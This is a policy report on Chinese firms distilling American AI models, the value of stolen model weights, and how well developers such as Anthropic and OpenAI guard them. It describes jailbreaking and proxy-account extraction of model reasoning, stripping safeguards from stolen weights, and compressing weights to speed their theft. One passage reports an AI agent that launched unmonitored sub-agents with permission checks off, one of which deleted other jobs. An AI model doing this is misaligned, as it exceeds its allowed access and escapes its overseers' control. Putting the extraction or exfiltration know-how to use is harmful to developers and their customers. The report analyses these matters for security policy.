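These figures are counts of exchanges, many of which did not become training examples. Moonshot showed Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it already had. Still, if Alibaba kept only one exchange in a hundred, it would have 1.5 million examples, about 140 times as many as the Shanghai researchers used.

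Anthropic says it traced the campaigns to specific companies "with high confidence". The evidence it cited in February included matching internet addresses, shared payment methods and request data that fitted the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this without the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

Other accounts broadly support this. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Lin Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that OpenAI also disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credited them to changes in the model's design.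 Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the September report.

On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's second report, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued their joint advisory, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. StepFun appears in neither of Anthropic's reports, and the advisory leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime, so the agencies did not just repeat Anthropic's list. According to MeriTalk, the agencies say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and that their targets included OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as well as Claude.

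The advisory also says that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. This claim is harder to establish than the existence of the campaigns. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. But another report suggests a larger role: a source told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime. Distillation probably matters a good deal to some of these companies, but nobody has publicly shown how much of their progress depends on it.

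### What the Chinese government knew

The agencies say only that the Chinese government likely knew of the campaigns, which would make them state-linked in the loosest sense.

The public evidence better supports the view that the Chinese government knows companies are distilling American models than the view that it orders them to. In January 2026 eight Chinese government agencies published a policy package that encourages distillation for use in manufacturing. Khaleej Times reports that Chinese government documents do not tell companies to distil American models. One source told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. If so, the ministry knows about the practice by now, but companies acting on government orders would have little reason to ask whether it was allowed.

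Moonshot and DeepSeek passed customer requests to Claude. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic believes was affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. DeepSeek forwarded the work of engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police force. A government that was closely directing the campaigns would surely have prevented this material from reaching an American company, although it could have known in general terms that distillation was going on.

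The White House had made its own accusation in April, in a memorandum from Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to the heads of government departments. Some headlines, such as the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, made it sound like an accusation of hacking. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) presented China itself as the accused.

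The memo's own wording, as quoted by Asia Times, is narrower. It blames "foreign entities, principally based in China", and describes two methods, using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" and jailbreaking (writing prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Both methods involve using a public service as a customer. Kratsios also concedes that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The memo names no company, according to Defense One (2026).

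China's foreign and commerce ministries call the accusations groundless. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, also called them a smear, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). When American officials raised the matter at private meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is a standard technique, but that doesn't answer the charge about false identities and stolen credit cards.

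### Theft, breach of contract or competition

American officials mostly call this copying theft. That is hard to justify for a model's answers, because the developer sells them to anyone who pays. The case is stronger for the model's full reasoning, which Anthropic hides and which distillers obtained by trickery.

A breach of contract is easier to show. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from training competing systems on Claude's answers without permission, and OpenAI's have a similar restriction with some exceptions. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. SenseTime bought its transcripts from vendors and may never have accepted Anthropic's terms for those conversations. Suing a company in another country is also slow, and closing the company's accounts achieves little when a reseller has thousands more.

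Others see the copying as ordinary competition, and some call the complaints hypocritical. American developers trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, and several face copyright suits over it. Fortune (2026) noted in its coverage of the February accusations that Anthropic had agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The charge of hypocrisy is fair against anyone who says that learning from another's work without consent is always theft. But it does not excuse fraud, which is the strongest part of the case against the Chinese companies. A company that opens 5,000 accounts under false names has deceived the seller, whether or not the law eventually permits training on the answers.

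Whether a government calls unauthorised distillation theft or breach of contract affects how it can respond. A charge of theft would support sanctions, while governments would normally leave a breach of contract for the companies to pursue in court. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that existing American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation.

### Defences and who pays for them

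Developers can check who their customers are. Anthropic may ask for proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from countries it doesn't serve, such as China, Russia and Iran, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Resellers can buy false papers, so these checks make distillation more expensive but don't stop it. Some honest customers will also have to prove their identity because they were travelling or using a service that hides their location.

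Developers can also look for single-user subscriptions that are active day and night, which are probably serving a whole team. This sign is less reliable than it used to be, because many honest customers now leave AI agents working overnight. Anthropic therefore combines it with other signs, such as many accounts that share a payment method and send nearly identical prompts at the same times.

Developers can help each other by sharing what they find. When Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker. A developer that defends itself well may therefore send distillers to a competitor. The agencies recommend sharing such information, and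 the White House promises in its memo that the government will share its own. This sharing could pass customers' account details to companies they never chose to deal with.

The agencies also advise "targeted response changes", in which a developer gives suspected distillers less useful answers. For example, it can shorten the reasoning or leave it out. In some ways this is worse than a ban for a wrongly suspected researcher, who may get poor results for weeks without knowing why.

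In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new measures had cut the data that distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes these measures. Customers with new accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning, and older Claude models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones. Two other models screen requests for extraction attempts. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began.

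Those results are impressive, but Anthropic measured them itself and only on its own service. A 99% cut to a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still leave the equivalent of 1.5 million exchanges. If the remaining data contain good reasoning, that may be plenty to teach a model a narrow skill. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the company doesn't know how long the measures will keep working against new techniques.

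Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%. If honest customers sent 100 million requests a day (an invented number) and the rate applied to each request, the filter could wrongly block up to 100,000 of them daily. Most blocked requests would still come from distillers if they were sending millions a day, but if they sent only 50,000, most could come from honest customers. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so some customers will pay for answers they never receive. Several developers have had to rewrite their software to fit the new restrictions. Anthropic loses revenue too, and says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

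### Penalties so far

The American government has threatened more action against distillation than it has taken. A week before the White House memo, members of the House introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In the memo, the White House promised to help companies coordinate their defences and to explore ways of holding foreign distillers accountable.

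In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft, as would addition to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by mid-October, the department had not added any Chinese developer of open-weight models to the list over distillation.

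A rule about chips may affect the accused companies sooner. Since 19 November, data centres outside China have needed American permission to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The rule affects several of the firms accused of distillation, though it does not punish distillation itself. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told Voice of America that defences against distillation slow the post-training behind intermediate releases, while a shortage of computing power delays the long pretraining runs that new flagship models need.

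### Why guarding the weights doesn't close this route

Distillation copies a model through its answers, so it doesn't require access to the weights file. Even if a developer kept the weights perfectly secure, it would still sell customers the model's answers, each of which reveals a little of what the model can do. Public money spent on secure buildings and network monitoring therefore does almost nothing against distillation, which depends on who gets an account and how much of the model's reasoning they can see.

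The surest defence against distillation is to sell access to fewer customers. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Few developers could afford to restrict all their models this way. Restricting access would also give a state that wanted a model's abilities more reason to steal its weights.

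## What a stolen model would be worth to a state

A state could download a somewhat weaker model for free, so stealing a better one is worth only the difference between the two, for as long as that difference lasts. Training costs are therefore a poor measure of what the state would gain. How much the difference matters depends on what the state wants the model for.

### Four uses for stolen weights

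The simplest use of a stolen model is to run it unchanged. An intelligence service could have it write software or summarise intercepted messages. The service could also rent the model under a false name, as the distillers do, but the developer might then see what the service was working on, as Anthropic saw the surveillance data from Chengdu.

A thief can also remove the model's safeguards. The developer's screening and bans don't apply to a stolen copy. The British government's AI Security Institute says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

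A state can use a stolen model to improve its own models, too. With the weights, it can distil the model as efficiently as the owner could, without the risk of losing access. It can also keep training the stolen model on its own material, such as military documents.

Finally, a thief can look for the model's weaknesses. It can try millions of inputs, without the developer seeing the failed attempts, until it finds a useful one, such as one that makes the model overlook a flaw in a program. It can then use that input against organisations that rely on the same model. This use loses its value when the developer retires the model, but until then it is a serious problem for any government that uses the model to check its software.

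### How many chips a thief would need

To use round, illustrative numbers, a stolen model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), each stored in one byte, would be a one-terabyte file. To run the model quickly, a server has to hold the whole file in its chips' memory. One large server is enough, because eight chips with 200 gigabytes each provide 1.6 terabytes, which leaves 600 gigabytes for the conversations in progress.

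If that server processes 5,000 tokens a second for all its users together, it processes 432 million a day. Dividing a day's demand in tokens by 432 million gives the number of servers needed.

| Use | Tokens per day | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 analysts, using 1 million tokens each | 200 million | 1 | 8 |
| 10 hacking operations, using 100 million tokens each | 1 billion | 3 | 24 |
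| 25,000 AI agents doing research day and night, at 50 tokens a second each | 108 billion | 250 | 2,000, plus those for their experiments |
| A public service with 10 million daily users, using 20,000 tokens each | 200 billion | 463 | 3,704 |

The token allowance for hacking comes from AISI, which gave models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt to attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real operation could need more tokens.

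Real models can be larger than the one in the example. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. Its file is about 1.56 terabytes, because the average parameter takes up little more than half a byte. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that running it takes at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and that one recommended set-up has 64 or more. American developers keep their models' sizes secret. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guesses that Claude Mythos is at least about as large as K3. If so, a stolen copy might fill several servers.

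An intelligence service could smuggle in a few dozen chips or borrow them from a company at home, so export controls on chips would do little to stop it from spying or hacking with a stolen model. The controls would limit anything that takes thousands of chips, such as selling the model to the public, automating research or training a successor. After a theft, they would therefore protect the developer's revenue better than other governments' secrets. Even Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions to its own model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 because demand exceeded what its chips could handle, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*.

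### Why theft may matter less than it seems

The free alternatives to a stolen model are good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) first matched the best open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

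Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the average at four months in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the same work takes a person. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

A stolen model would also soon lose its advantage over open models. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every *T* months, and open models are *L* months behind, the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*T*) times as long as the best open model can. Mozilla puts the lag at 4.4 months and the doubling time of closed models at 5.5, which gives a ratio of 1.74. For hacking tasks, The Decoder reports a lag and a doubling time of 5.7 months each, so the ratio is two. If a thief took the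 best closed model available to the public, open models would match it within half a year if they kept improving at the same rate.

For some purposes, such as breaking into ordinary companies, a state may not need a stolen model, because it can already download a capable one. The testing company Vals had AI models try to break into simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol that only approved customers can use met about 81% of the goals, at $17 to $46 per attempt. An open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%, at $2 to $3 per attempt. Epoch AI found in October that another open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

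Stolen weights don't reveal the know-how that produced them, such as which data the developer chose, which experiments failed, or how its engineers kept thousands of chips working together for months. When the developer releases a better model, a state that can't train an equivalent has to steal again to keep up.

### Why it may matter more

Closed models can lead by more in the skills a state cares about than they do on average across many skills. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a test whose questions they have seen, so public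 tests may understate the lag.

Progress also comes in jumps. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about five months later, GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own, and anyone could download it.

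Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but their account shows that a theft in April would have deprived defenders of their five-month head start. A few months is a long time for someone who has a list of unpatched flaws and no competition, even if it sounds minor as a measure of technical progress.

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Raschka warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a thief who could steal a released model's weights might well be able to steal those of its unreleased successor.

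The best evidence of what such models are worth came on 5 December 2026, in a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI (Anthropic, 2026). The companies announced that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that take far too long to solve without a secret key, and a weakness in the mathematics can provide a shortcut. The companies told the American government about the weaknesses and are withholding their methods. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

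A state that had stolen one of these models over the summer might have found the same weaknesses and told nobody. That possibility is the best answer to the argument that stolen models age quickly. The model would be out of date within months, but a discovery made with it would stay useful until everyone had switched to new encryption. Even then, the state could go on reading messages it had recorded before the switch. Protothema notes the concern that foreign intelligence services are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later.

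It is unclear how useful the discovery would be. The companies haven't said which algorithms are weak, how practical an attack would be, or how much computing the work took. They also had experts who knew what to ask. But the American government's reaction suggests that it sees great value in the discovery. The National Security Agency asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appear to have continued. Washington had already blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in June, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide, according to South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. The government may have overreacted, but governments don't usually restrict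 a product that rivals can match for free.

Theft could also take away a country's freedom to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can delay risky development only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they waited longer. On that view, a theft that cut a six-month lead to one month would leave them one month for delay instead of six. Qian replies in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. If no lead is ever enough, the country would not have slowed down anyway, and a theft would make little difference to its caution.

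### What would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on the gap between the best unreleased models on each side, and nobody has published a figure for it. Raschka found that the best open-weight model is three months behind the best American product. If that is right, and American developers' private models are four months ahead of their products while Chinese developers' private models are two months ahead of theirs, the gap between the private models is 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 months. The four and the two are guesses, and changing them could make the gap much larger or remove it.

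The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already compares released American and Chinese models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, from June 2026, had about the same overall ability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. CAISI could run the same tests on American developers' unreleased models and record the dates, but officials would have to rely on intelligence for the Chinese ones.

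The companies could also tell the government how much computing the cryptography work took. If one server could have done it in a month, chip controls offer no protection and the weights need guarding almost as closely as the codes themselves. A thief with only the weights would struggle to repeat the work if it took tens of thousands of chips. A stolen model's value also depends on how quickly organizations move to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but a bank or ministry that took until 2030 would give a thief three more years to attack it.

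A stolen model's value also depends on how much it speeds up the thief's own research. Researchers could test this by giving two teams the same chips and the same weak model to improve, and letting only one team use the weights of a much stronger model. If that team finished in half the time, theft would be worth far more than the lag suggests.

On present evidence, a state that stole a model already on sale would gain a few months in most fields and perhaps half a year in hacking. An unreleased model could be worth much more, because a single discovery made with it might stay useful for years. A developer with a limited security budget should therefore protect a new model most heavily before release, although that is also when its own researchers most want easy access to it.

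### Training data and algorithmic insights

Developers' release choices suggest that they value their training data highly. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open-weight releases, in which developers give away the finished model, and found that none included the full recipe for the training data needed to make another. According to Big Technology, Meta researcher Ravid Shwartz Ziv calls data the most important part of a model and says few companies release it.

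Good training data also keeps its value longer than a model does. A set of problems and solutions written by expert chemists can help train this year's model and next year's, whatever their design. But the thief needs chips and time to turn the data into a model, and some data becomes outdated. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training continually on feedback from their users. A thief who copied this feedback would not get any that was collected after the theft.

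The value of insights is easier to estimate, because many of them save computing power. Moonshot says that design changes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power and data into ability. If that is right, a rival that stole an equally good insight could do with 10,000 chips what used to take 25,000. Efficiency has historically doubled every eight months, so a gain of 2.5 times equals log₂(2.5) × 8, or about ten and a half months of progress. That is more than three times the lag Raschka measured between finished models. The 2.5 figure is Moonshot's own and covers several changes, so a single stolen insight would usually be worth less.

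Chip controls make insights more valuable to steal, because a country short of chips can't make up for a missing insight by using more chips. Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, who was on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told a House subcommittee that the government has a critical national security interest in protecting leading AI companies' trade secrets. If a government restricts chips but leaves those secrets poorly guarded, a rival may be able to make up for much of the lost computing power by stealing them.

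## How well AI developers are protected today

A developer that is safe from criminals can still be easy for an intelligence service to breach, so calling a developer secure means little without naming the attacker. RAND's 2024 study of model weights includes a scale that rates security by the kind of attacker it can withstand, and the ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic that became public in December 2026 use that scale.

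### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND sorts attackers into five grades, called Operational Capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the people, money and access behind a single operation. OC1 covers amateurs and OC2 opportunistic professionals. OC3 includes well-known criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee or a senior researcher.

The top two grades in RAND's scale, OC4 and OC5, are state operations. RAND compares an OC4 operation to 100 experienced people working for a year with up to $10 million, a state's legal protection and its power to intercept communications. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 such operations a year. An OC5 operation is like 1,000 people working for several years with up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public. Even the most capable states run only a handful of these.

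Each grade of attacker has a matching Security Level. A developer at SL3 should be able to stop attackers up to OC3, but not an ordinary state operation.

To work out what each level requires, RAND asked experts how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each of the 38 methods it had identified for stealing weights. The table gives their estimates for six of these methods.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
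|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack software that the victim hasn't updated | 40–60% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Find and use a flaw that nobody else knows about | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribe an employee or win one over | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Get a spy hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Get into a network with no outside connection | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
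| Break in with weapons | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

Criminals (OC3) would find it nearly infeasible to get a spy hired at an AI developer, while an ordinary state operation (OC4) has about even odds and a top-priority one (OC5) is likely to succeed. The odds for bribery vary much less, since criminals can also afford bribes. Of all the attack methods listed, two have a better than 80% chance of success at OC3, nine at OC4 and 20 at OC5.

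The experts estimated the chance of success against an imagined average technology company with only the basic defences of SL1. They counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. Their figures are therefore not the odds of stealing OpenAI's weights. Each figure is also for a single attempt. An attacker with a 10% chance per attempt who can make ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

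RAND normally assigns the defence against an attack method to the lowest security level at which the attacker has more than a 20% chance of succeeding with it. Defences against planted employees therefore start at SL4, so a developer could meet SL3 with no particular protection against a spy who applies for a job. The cut-off seems lenient, because a criminal group with a 15% chance of success counts as unable to use a method, even though many such groups could try it. RAND adjusted the levels after talking to experts, partly to add overlapping defences in case one failed, so some gaps may be smaller than the rule implies.

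All the scores are expert judgements. The 32 people RAND interviewed included 14 senior staff at frontier developers and six government national security specialists. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of scores, so RAND describes the result as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average. The experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about OC1 to OC3, so the scores for states are the least reliable. RAND thinks those scores may be too low, because states hide their best methods and can reuse tools they have already paid for.

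### The ratings for OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters said it could not verify the report, in a story carried by Daily Sabah.

Some outlets changed the wording in ways that matter. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, writes that the companies are "at or below" SL3, which could mean SL1. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, uses the same phrase, but the article's summary puts both companies below SL3.

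Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council, has studied both companies' security practices. She told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers well below the level needed to keep out a state as capable as China. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies could do a lot more.

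In the replies ProtoThema reports, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disputed the rating. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security that required government and industry to work together. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

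If the rating is right, both companies can probably stop most criminals but can't count on stopping an ordinary state operation. Such an operation costs up to $10 million on RAND's scale, very little compared with the billions that developers invest in their best models. A state could therefore have a reasonable chance of success without making AI theft one of its top priorities.

### What Anthropic says about its own defences

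Anthropic protects its stronger models to its own ASL-3 standard, which differs from RAND's SL3. Its February 2026 risk report describes a programme meant to stop most attackers that don't work for states. The programme is not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders" or state attackers who can, for example, string together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

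Anthropic's August report kept both exclusions, according to a security blogger's reading of its 186 pages (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar. Anthropic is admitting that it falls short itself, but its statement is weaker evidence about its rivals, whose defences it can't inspect.

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" by access, not skill, as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An engineer with such access who simply copied files would qualify. RAND includes insiders with significant access in OC3, so a developer whose security standard leaves them out has not fully met SL3. Anthropic's own documents therefore support Rosen's assessment, at least for Anthropic.

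Anthropic has defences against these attackers even though the standard excludes them. An intruder who has stolen an employee's password also needs the employee's physical security key and an approved device, and has to connect from an approved network. A second employee must agree to any request for access to the weights. Privileged cloud logins expire after an hour, and cloud settings block attempts to save weights outside Anthropic's own storage. If the intruder gets through all this, limits on outgoing data slow the copying, which gives the company's monitoring more time to catch it.

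These are sensible measures, and several would also hinder a dishonest employee, but their quality is harder to judge. Anthropic lists ten controls, but according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them in the public August report and didn't reveal which six. The secrecy is understandable, since a list of weaknesses would help attackers, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell which controls work well.

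One incident in the August report suggests how a theft could go unnoticed. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with permission checks switched off, and none of them were monitored. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted many other jobs. The company believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. An agent that only copied data would have left no such damage, though a large transfer might still have set off other alarms. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters.

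Anthropic started a major effort to improve its security in April 2026, after concluding that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

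thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's weight security was still at ASL-3 in August. In December, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. Six weeks is a significant delay in an industry where a lead lasts about three months. But Anthropic's scaling policy includes SL4 in its recommendations for the industry, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and the reported rating puts Anthropic at least one level below that.

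### OpenAI and the developers without a rating

OpenAI began tightening its security in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Babel's *FT*, which summarises a Financial Times report from July 2025, describes a policy called "information tenting", introduced in summer 2024, that sharply reduced the number of people with access to new algorithms. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the project in shared offices. OpenAI also moved much of its technology to computers with no outside connection, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, and blocked all internet connections except those it had specifically approved.

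These measures go beyond what most companies do. They predate the December rating by more than a year, so either they didn't go far enough or OpenAI had weaknesses elsewhere. For example, a network with no outside connection can't serve customers, so copies of the weights have to be on machines that are online.

The December ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they do not show whether Google, Meta or xAI is safer or less safe. Google failed for more than a year to notice Linwei Ding's uploads, and a Meta model leaked in 2023, but these incidents are a poor substitute for ratings because both companies have had time to improve since. An official who wants to compare developers would have to ask each for an assessment against the same scale.

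Many Chinese developers publish their weights, but they also have unreleased models, training data and methods that foreign intelligence services would presumably like to see. The same scale would apply to them, with American agencies among the likely attackers. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011.

### How long it takes to copy the weights

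Limits on outgoing data make use of the large size of model weight files, which is the one natural advantage defenders have. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* singles out these limits, among more than 100 controls, as unusually specific to protecting weights. They do little for an ordinary company, because a customer database or a folder of emails is small enough to be stolen quickly.

The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave. Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits, so copying them at 100 megabits a second takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. The table compares this with the time needed under a limit of 50 gigabytes a day, and shows how the times change if the thief first compresses the file sixteenfold. All the figures are illustrative.

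| Limit on outgoing data | Full file (2 terabytes) | Compressed file (125 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | Under 3 hours |
| 50 gigabytes a day | 40 days | 2.5 days |

The longer a theft takes, the more likely it is to be caught, because the defender has a new chance to notice it every day. If the chance of detection were 5% a day (an invented figure), a thief would have about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of finishing a 40-day copy undetected. If compression cut the copying time to 2.5 days, that chance would rise to about 88%.

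Until recently, it was unclear whether a thief could compress a model that much. A company that serves a model to customers needs weights its chips can use immediately, so it can't compress them very far, but a thief can accept a badly degraded file and repair it later with some extra training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small Alibaba model with 1.5 billion parameters.

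The researchers compressed the weights to an average of 1.15 bits per parameter, rebuilt the model, and repaired it by training it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% as many as in its original training. The repaired model lost only 1.6% in accuracy on a standard multiple-choice exam. They also gave the same training to a model with random weights, which did no better than guessing. The knowledge must therefore have survived in the compressed file, because the repair was far too short to teach it.

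The evidence for larger models is thinner. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to about 1.5 bits per parameter and given much less repair training, scored 48.5 on the exam, compared with 34 for an earlier compression method and about 25 for guessing. For a model with 70 billion parameters, which is still far smaller than today's best models, Brown and colleagues measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. From this they suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible, but they didn't show that the compressed model would still work.

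The sixteenfold figure also depends on the file starting at around 16 bits per parameter. Some developers already store their models more compactly. Kimi K3's published file uses about 4.5 bits per parameter, so compressing it to 1.15 bits would shrink it less than fourfold, to about 400 gigabytes. At 50 gigabytes a day, stealing the compressed file would take eight days, which is still much worse for the defender than the month or so needed for the full file.

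A developer could lower the limit. To make the 125-gigabyte copy take 40 days again, it could let out only about 3 gigabytes a day. That might be possible for a cluster that only trains models, but a public service has to send its customers their answers. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. Ten million such users would need 300 gigabytes a day.

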